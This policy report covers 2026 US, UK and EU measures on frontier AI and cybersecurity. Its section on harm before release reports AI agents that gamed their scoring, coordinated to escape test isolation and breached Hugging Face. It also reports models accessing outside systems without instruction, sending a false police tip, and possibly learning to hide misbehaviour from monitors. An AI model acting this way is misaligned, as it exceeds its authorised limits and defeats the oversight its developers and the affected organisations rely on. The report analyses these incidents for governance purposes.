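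Hospitals and utilities don't have to follow the directive, though it may help some of them indirectly. FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules mandatory from 7 December for the cloud companies it approves. A hospital that stores its records with one of those companies could get faster repairs without doing anything itself.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, 12 days after its deadline. Mondaq's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* explains that the order envisaged companies scanning software with advanced AI models, the software's makers writing patches for the flaws found, and infrastructure operators installing the patches. GOLD EAGLE is meant to keep agencies from scanning the same programs twice and to tell everyone which flaws to fix first.

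The clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix anything. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected at a hearing on 3 June that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Warner had seen a draft with stronger terms. Treasury Secretary Bessent replied that only the deadline for forming the clearinghouse had changed, from 90 days to 30. A mandatory scheme might have brought in more reports from companies that would rather keep a flaw quiet, but it would have done less about the shortage of people to write patches, which was already the bottleneck in fixing the flaws Anthropic had found.

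At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run GOLD EAGLE from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It was also unclear how long findings would stay within the program and whether a participating software maker could warn its own customers. A utility outside the program might therefore learn of a flaw only when the patch comes out, at the same time as attackers. The government has refused to give Protect Democracy records that include the terms on which AI companies join.

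Based on the Treasury's public statements, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* expected an early focus on banks. It also warned that companies had a reason to hesitate, because the main legal protections for sharing such information would expire on 30 September 2026. Water utilities have at least one way to participate. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* says that the group takes part, passes useful information to its members, and can tell them where to apply to join directly.

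The number of reports may become GOLD EAGLE's biggest problem. Jay Gazlay, who manages software flaws at CISA, said on 28 October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them as they arrive (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). At one hour each, 200,000 cases would keep 100 people busy for a year. But Gazlay said most flaws "can be safely ignored", because attackers can't reach them or can't do much with them.

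That is sound advice for an agency with too few staff, but Gazlay also gave an example that complicates it. His team had used a frontier model to examine a widely used product and turned a minor flaw that could only interrupt service into one that let an attacker run code remotely. A flaw that was safe to ignore in October may become urgent once attackers have a better model, so GOLD EAGLE would have to re-rank its old cases as models improve.

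Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that GOLD EAGLE could help organizations decide what to patch first. The White House said in July that GOLD EAGLE was already receiving and ranking reports. The number of fixes operators have installed because of it would be better evidence that it helps, but neither that announcement nor Gazlay's account gives that number.

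### Small operators and CISA's capacity

The order's promise to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities had produced the least by December. On 25 November the White House published a summary of the administration's work, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The summary credits GOLD EAGLE with expanding private companies' access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Neither the EdexLive article nor MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* mentions a rural hospital, community bank or local utility that has received a covered model.

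Such a model might not help a small operator much anyway. A rural hospital could use it to look for weak settings on its own network, but the hospital would need someone to check the results, and it can't rewrite the software that holds its patient records. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the consulting firm PwC, made a similar point about the clearinghouse in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. She said most companies will benefit only if they can absorb what it sends them, and that a flood of technical findings would make it less effective. CISA or a group like WaterISAC could probably help more by running the model for many small operators and sending each one a short list of things to fix.

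CISA would need staff for that. It lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and witnesses or members at a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 said it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to add more than 400 more in the coming months. Even if they all arrive, the agency will probably still have several hundred fewer people than it had in January 2025.

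CISA may be slow to hire the staff it needs. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June that the agency needed around 600 more employees and might take a year to find them. In September, about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance. CISA also began a yearlong review of its services in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

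On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, $77 million (about 3 percent) more than the year before, MeriTalk reports. The proposal includes over $60 million for hiring in critical positions, or about $150,000 for each of the 400 people CISA expects to add. It also calls for at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for every state or territory. The advisers are perhaps most relevant to small utilities, though one person could hardly have helped all of the more than 30 Minnesota water systems that attackers hit in July. At least $5 million would pay for AI-enabled security testing for civilian agencies, but not for utilities.

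### The developers' own programs

Developers were giving defenders early access before the order existed. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with roughly 50 organizations, and on 2 June it announced an expansion to about 200. The best-documented results are in ordinary software, such as Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox.

Having four times as many partners should speed up the search for flaws, but it will speed up repairs only if the new partners can make the repairs themselves. A company that maintains its own code can fix the flaws the model finds, but a partner that mainly uses other people's software has to report them and wait in the maintainer's existing queue.

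OpenAI uses tiered access, which lets defenders the company trusts do more with a model than ordinary customers can. This could reach many more people, including a lone security engineer at a county hospital, than a program for selected organizations. The risk is that an attacker could gain control of a trusted account or get one by posing as a defender.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave its partners only 13 days before the general release. Glasswing's first partners had about nine weeks between the program's start and the public release of Fable 5.

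### Does the head start work?

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives selected defenders a new model on day 0. The defenders find a flaw in the software of a common pump controller on day 5, and the controller's maker releases a patch on day 20. Utility A installs the patch on day 40, the model becomes public on day 60, and Utility B installs the patch on day 120.

Utility A is safe from this flaw 20 days before the public gets the model, while Utility B remains exposed for 60 days after that. Early access still helps B, because if the model had been public from day 0 and everyone had worked at the same pace, attackers with the model would have had up to 120 days to use the flaw against B.

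The head start works this well only if the partners find the flaws attackers would use, the makers repair them, and operators install the repairs before the release. Attackers must also have no other way to exploit the flaws in the meantime.

Partners find flaws only in the software they examine. Glasswing's published examples are mostly in operating systems, browsers and open-source components, and much industrial software falls outside those categories. If the maker of the pump controller is not a partner and nobody else has the controller's code, the defenders may miss the flaw. Both utilities would then be exposed when the model was released.

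Expecting a repair by day 20 is also optimistic, because maintainers had patched few of Glasswing's serious findings after six weeks. If the controller's maker took the customary 90 days, it would issue the repair on day 95. Utility A, which needs 20 days to install a repair, would finish on day 115 and Utility B on day 195, both too late. With a 13-day preview like the one for GPT-5.6, even a repair on day 20 would come a week after the public release.

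Utility B is probably not unusually slow at installing repairs. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. CyberScoop reports that CISA quoted these figures from a report by the telecommunications company Verizon. An organization that took 43 days would finish on day 63 of the invented timeline, three days too late. The catalog lists flaws that attackers are already using, so organizations are probably slower to fix other flaws.

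Verizon's figures aren't specific to operational technology, where repairs usually take longer because staff may have to stop the equipment. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance every six months and installs patches only then. A patch that arrives at a random point in that cycle waits 91 days on average, so the average repair would happen on day 111. About 22 percent of such plants would have a planned stop in the 40 days between the patch and the public release. An emergency stop would allow an earlier repair, but a water company would have to weigh the certain cost of stopping against the risk of an attack that might not happen.

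Attackers can also learn about the flaw from the patch. If they can then exploit it with tools they already have, the danger begins on day 20. The table shows how many days each utility is at risk.

| | Model public from day 0 | Early access, attackers wait for the model | Early access, attackers learn from the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility A, repaired on day 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Utility B, repaired on day 120 | 120 | 60 | 100 |

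If attackers learn from the patch, early access saves each utility only 20 days. That estimate may be too pessimistic when attackers rely on open models. One such model, Kimi K3, could not turn browser patches into complete attacks in government tests, although a pump controller is probably an easier target than Chrome.

Attackers might also get an equally good model elsewhere, since open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in AISI's July estimate. But that gap could help slow utilities. If attackers can't use the public model because of its safeguards and have to wait at least four months for an open one, Utility B finishes its repairs just in time. Safeguards don't stop every attacker, though, as the GTG-1002 spying campaign and the Monterrey break-in showed.

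Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, argues that early access programs delay getting the models to defenders who could use them today. That is true for defenders outside the program, but whether the delay harms them depends on what attackers have. Attackers gain no advantage if they must also wait for the model's release on day 60, but if an equally capable open model appears on day 30, they get a month's head start on every defender still waiting for the closed one.

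The head start therefore seems most valuable for software that updates itself, such as browsers and many cloud services, because users are protected soon after the maker finishes the patch. It is less valuable for pumps and circuit breakers. Utility B could make better use of the time by taking the controller off the internet, separating its control network from its office network and testing its backups. CISA's CI Fortify program, which is supposed to help operators maintain essential services during major disruptions, addresses this part of the problem and doesn't depend on anyone finding the flaw first.

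### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the order, the government and developers will select trusted partners together, "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order has no criteria for choosing them. The two aims can also lead to different choices, since a software company might use a new model for secure innovation without defending any infrastructure.

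The head-start argument suggests giving access first to makers and maintainers of widely used software, then to organizations that scan for flaws on behalf of small operators. If one company makes the controllers for 1,000 utilities, giving that company the model should protect more people than giving it to any one utility. A large utility with its own security team might also qualify, because it could find out how flaws affect a working plant.

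At present, developers apparently propose partners from their own customer lists. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria based on function, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, argues that without explicit criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organization is eligible. The criteria would presumably cover what an applicant does for infrastructure, so a small firm that maintains hospital software could qualify even if it wasn't already an important customer of an AI company.

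The Cato Institute worries that officials could use secret selection for political ends, rewarding a friendly company with early access or making a critic wait. Outsiders would have no published rule to check the decision against. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the testing but warned that the order should not become a way to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons. Neither concern depends on evidence of past abuse, because a company refused unfairly would have trouble proving it while the criteria, names and reasons are all secret.

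There is a reasonable case for leaving officials some discretion. They may know from intelligence that a foreign government is targeting a certain kind of controller, and want the company that makes it to have the model within days. A fixed list of criteria could slow them down, and publishing a special exception could reveal what they know. An organization might also meet every criterion on paper but have an employee whom the FBI suspects of spying. Officials need to be able to reject a partner without publicly explaining why.

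This is a better argument for discretion over individual cases than for having no published criteria. The government already publishes broad eligibility rules for security clearances and keeps the evidence about each applicant private. It could do the same here, with an emergency exception and a confidential review for organizations it turns down. Published criteria would also remain in place when staff change. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the companies' lists of proposed partners, is due to become part of a reorganized White House structure. A hospital software firm hoping for access cannot know whether the next officials will choose as the last ones did.

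## Harm done before release, during training and testing

A review tied to a model's release can't prevent damage that the model does before then. In 2026, AI agents that developers were still training or testing got into the systems of companies and public bodies, though nobody had asked them to. At least one of the models was never meant for release, so it would never have triggered a review under Executive Order 14409.

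### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that agents OpenAI was testing ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing machines between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents also gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.

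OpenAI was measuring the models' full hacking ability, so it had switched off some safeguards. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI says most of the activity came from a research model for internal use only, and calls the attack an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* gives the main figures: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to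 fool the scoring system. They divided up the work, and one agent issued about 10 percent of the assignments. A test that runs one agent at a time would reveal little about what hundreds can do together.

The warning signs began in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another during training runs. By the end of that month, some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI took the affected internal service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents were communicating through it again. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. It later admitted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

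The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on general release on 9 July after weeks of government testing. That testing did not prevent the attack, because the weakness was in the computers OpenAI used for its own tests. OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, which would mean Sol was more dangerous inside the company than in public use.

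### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had breached three outside organizations during tests. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorized access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

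Anthropic mainly blamed errors in how people set up and ran the tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the agents broke through barriers that were in place.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that agents also reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the Australian government's benefits agency, and forms belonging to the US State Department. The Associated Press had reported in September that OpenAI's agents probed US government sites. The TechRadar article does not describe what the agents did on the Medicare portal, but it says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three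 companies in May.

In one incident that involved no break-in, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not notice for 72 days.

The article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The executive's own tally of all incidents is more than 80, but he gives no list that others could check, and his company benefits when customers worry about AI agents. None of the victims he names is a power or water company, though an agent that strays onto a government health portal could presumably also reach a utility's exposed controller.

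Britain's AI Security Institute saw similar behavior in a simulation, where it could do no harm, The Next Web reported in September. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through their suppliers, on targets outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Nobody had asked either model to do this.

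The British result shows that testing before release can reveal a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, if testers look for it. The June order's classified benchmark assesses "advanced cyber capabilities", which is a different property, because two models could have the same hacking skill while only one attacks targets it was never given.

### The October practices

On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator has imposed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

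In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in July, when the same event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without any hacking, for example when an agent moves physical machinery, makes a payment or contacts outsiders without permission. The false tip to the police fits this description.

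An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, because an agent that strays from its task needs different repairs from one that someone has hijacked. The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot, and the distinction makes little practical difference to an organization that an agent has broken into.

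The definition is harder to apply to Anthropic's cases. If testers tell a model to attack a network they believe is simulated, but it is real, they have asked for an attack, but not on a real network. The agencies probably meant to include such cases, since one of their examples is an agent exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error".

Many of the practices are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list, and keeping them from altering the logs. The agencies also assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit" any weakness in the controls, an assumption that ordinary software doesn't require. They advise companies to start or resume training runs, tests and deployments only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

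Before restarting after an incident, developers should confirm that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work and check that the new controls would have caught what happened, for instance by replaying the agents' actions, according to The National Law Review. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, and the agents were soon misusing it again. A thorough replay of the May events might have exposed the problem before the attack, though agents can find routes that no earlier incident has revealed.

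If an incident happens during training, the practices also call for recovery methods that don't make later misbehavior harder to detect. A developer that penalizes a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving might teach the model to hide its misbehavior from the monitor instead of stopping it.

Developers should notify anyone whose systems were affected, meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to the NIST center and the NSA. This would give the government information that no release test provides, such as how often agents exceed their limits in daily use.

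The practices are voluntary, and no official checks whether developers follow them. They may still gain some legal weight, since lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably.

They also address developers and testers, and offer little to the organizations that agents break into. The TechRadar article points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its earliest records, and after four months those records would be gone. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guidance on computer incidents and may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

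### The White House accord

Seventeen days before the practices came out, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior "during training and deployment" and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
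- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work

The accord is not legally enforceable, though the president called it "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the NIST center, so the two voluntary schemes cover different groups of companies.

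Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's commentary, contrasts the accord with the June order and suggests that the White House "went in the other direction", from government scrutiny to corporate self-policing. It is right that companies, not the government, do the checking under the accord, but the accord also applies earlier in a model's development than the order does, and it covers models that are never released.

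On 3 December administration officials and the companies set dates for some of the commitments, which CNA reported:

| Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
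| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor hired in December may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. It could help write them in that time, but it would then be judging its own work. Each company also has its own internal standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so the six companies' audits could vary greatly in difficulty. However, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, which could reduce these differences over time.

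### Which cases each measure covers

The June order, the October practices and the accord apply to different events. The table shows which cases fall within the terms of each. It does not show which attacks each would have stopped, because the practices and the accord came after these incidents and neither is legally binding.

| Case | Review under the June order | October practices | Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
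| OpenAI's internal model at Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI planned no release | Yes, as well as the warning signs in May | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at Hugging Face | Covers the model before release, but not OpenAI's later tests of it | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models at three organizations | Only a model headed for release, and only its hacking ability | Probably, depending on what counts as instructed | Yes |
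| Medicare portal and US government sites | Only a model headed for release, and only its hacking ability | Yes, if the actions were significant and uninstructed | Yes |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No, because it involved no hacking | Yes | Perhaps, as a failure of the model's behavior |
| A criminal using a released model against a utility | Yes, this is the danger the order addresses | No, because someone instructed the model | Partly, through monitoring of abilities |

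The last row is a reason to keep testing models before release. A company could contain its agents perfectly during training and then sell a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. The practices wouldn't catch that, because an agent that follows a criminal's instructions is still under its operator's control.

A review before release could also help indirectly in the other cases. If testers found that a model tended to attack targets outside its task, as the British testers did with Astra, the developer would have good reason to tighten its own test environment, though this would help only with later tests.

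### The case for oversight from training onward

The argument for starting oversight earlier is that a model can do damage as soon as it has tools, hacking skill and a route to the outside world. In 2026, several models had all three before their developers considered releasing them. Oversight that begins with a planned release starts too late for some models and misses those that developers never plan to release.

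Before the incidents, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments to prepare for cases where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. OpenAI now supports binding rules too, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face attack in calling on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. After its own costly accident, OpenAI may gain from rules that put its competitors to the same expense, but it also knows better than most what went wrong.

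A government could oversee training and testing by requiring permission for each training run, by placing inspectors inside companies, or by setting security rules and requiring prompt reports when something goes wrong. The incidents best support the third approach. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the immediate failures were in isolating the agents, monitoring them and setting up the tests. Officials could write rules about those tasks without judging whether a company should train a model at all. They would also find it hard to make sensible decisions about permission for training before there is a model to test.

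Testing is itself risky, because agents can escape, as OpenAI's did during a test with reduced safeguards. Government testers also handle such models, so they need the same precautions as developers. The October practices cover any organization that evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

#### Cost

Each company releases models a few times a year but trains and tests them internally all the time. One person would need about 2,300 hours, or more than a working year, to read the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident at two minutes each. The NIST center, which had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, could not watch every run at six companies.

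Most of the monitoring therefore has to be automatic, and developers have to pay for it. OpenAI plans to use more computing power to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Officials could limit their costs by auditing a company's controls periodically and investigating only serious incidents. The practices also limit costs by letting one risk assessment cover several runs.

Even this would be excessive for a small developer whose models can barely hack. It would make sense to apply the rules only to agents above some level of hacking ability. Someone would have to measure that ability during training, though, and the results would be as uncertain near the threshold as those of any other test.

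#### Secrecy

Inspectors who see a model in training also learn how the company builds it, and that knowledge is more useful to a rival than an early look at a finished product. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would protect secrets but make an evaluator more dependent on a single customer.

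Both companies qualified the report. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek the right to approve the full text.

The METR investigation shows how much outside investigators depend on the company's goodwill. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stand by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right of access would have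 less reason to worry about being invited back.

Developers can fairly object, on grounds of secrecy, to publishing everything inspectors see. They have a weaker case for keeping inspectors out, since they already share unreleased models with government testers under confidentiality terms.

#### Legal authority

The government has even less power over training than over release. The export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic wouldn't apply when an American AI agent breaks into an American company's servers, because that is not an export.

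President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on companies' AI training plans. A president could try to use it to demand reports on control incidents and near-misses too, which would tell the government when a company's controls were failing. Officials would probably need a new law from Congress to order the company to stop a training run or repair its test environment. Senators were already considering whether to require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

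## How other governments test frontier models

Britain tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, much as the NIST center does. The European Union requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models themselves and can fine those that don't. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers the content of the chatbot's answers.

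| Regime | Who runs the test | Compulsory? | After a bad result | Tie to infrastructure law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (June order) | Agencies led by the NSA | No | Officials can warn the developer and influence who gets early access | None that binds operators |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute | No | The institute can advise the developer and warn ministers | Separate, though ministers are considering a link |
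| European Union | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" on the EU market | The Commission can demand changes, withdraw the model or impose a fine | Separate, but developers must report serious disruption of infrastructure |
| China | The provider or a firm it hires, and then officials | Yes, for public services that could sway opinion | The service cannot lawfully open to the public | Separate |

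### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for later ones. AISI describes its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". Besides hacking, it studies biology, chemistry, the strength of safeguards and chatbots' ability to change political opinions.

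Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, put its technical staff at "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In late October the government said it would invest another £120 million in the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

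According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their best models. Its testers may therefore not know whether a model learned to solve a kind of puzzle or saw a very similar one in training. The institute can warn the developer and the rest of the government about a dangerous model, but it cannot delay the release. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with some agencies and companies.

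Pressure to change this grew through 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if voluntary testing stopped working.

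On 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses, called for an AI law and a single AI regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, notes that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The proposed regulator could do both, and could also withdraw risky systems from the market.

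Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body covering every sector may not know enough about each. They also point out that developers keep changing their products after release. The first objection has some merit for an AI tool that screens job applicants or reads X-rays. It is weaker for hacking tests, because the same model can be used to attack a bank and a hospital, and testers need much the same skills for both. The second objection applies to any test before release, including the NSA's.

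*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. A new regulator could pause risky training, require independent checks of developers' safety claims, and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would remain a separate technical body.

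There is a good argument for that separation. Developers now show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they would probably be less open with testers who could ban the product. But the regulator would need AISI's findings to make sensible decisions, and developers would soon learn that it could see them. Separation may preserve some of their trust, but AISI would need a legal right of access to see what developers stopped sharing voluntarily.

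The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of November. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI was due for debate on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

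British infrastructure law is separate from this testing. The main measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October and would update the security duties of essential services. Ministers had already extended it to data centers. They now plan amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near-misses and on reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo warned that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as a water company, and not to the developer of the AI agent that broke in. The water company might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

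### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the developer. It has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attackers.

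The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the European threshold but was below the American one.

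The lower threshold covers more models, but as a measure of hacking ability, it has the same weakness. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on attack code could take far less.

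#### The Code of Practice

The act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance with the law another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

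That chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: "cyber offence"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The description of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and mentions models that find flaws automatically or write the code to exploit them. A hacking test is therefore a normal part of complying with the code, whereas a developer can decline one under the June order.

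Under the code, signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must evaluate the model, in most cases with independent outside evaluators as well, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. If the risk is above the level they set, they must reduce it before going ahead.

The developer therefore both chooses the threshold and runs the test. The House of Commons committee heard evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The AI Office can challenge a threshold it finds too lenient, but it has no list of hacking scores above which a release is unlawful. The NSA's threshold, by contrast, is the same for every company.

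#### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

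The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of less than €500 million up to €15 million. The largest developers could afford even the maximum fine, so the power to withdraw a model from the EU market is probably the stronger threat.

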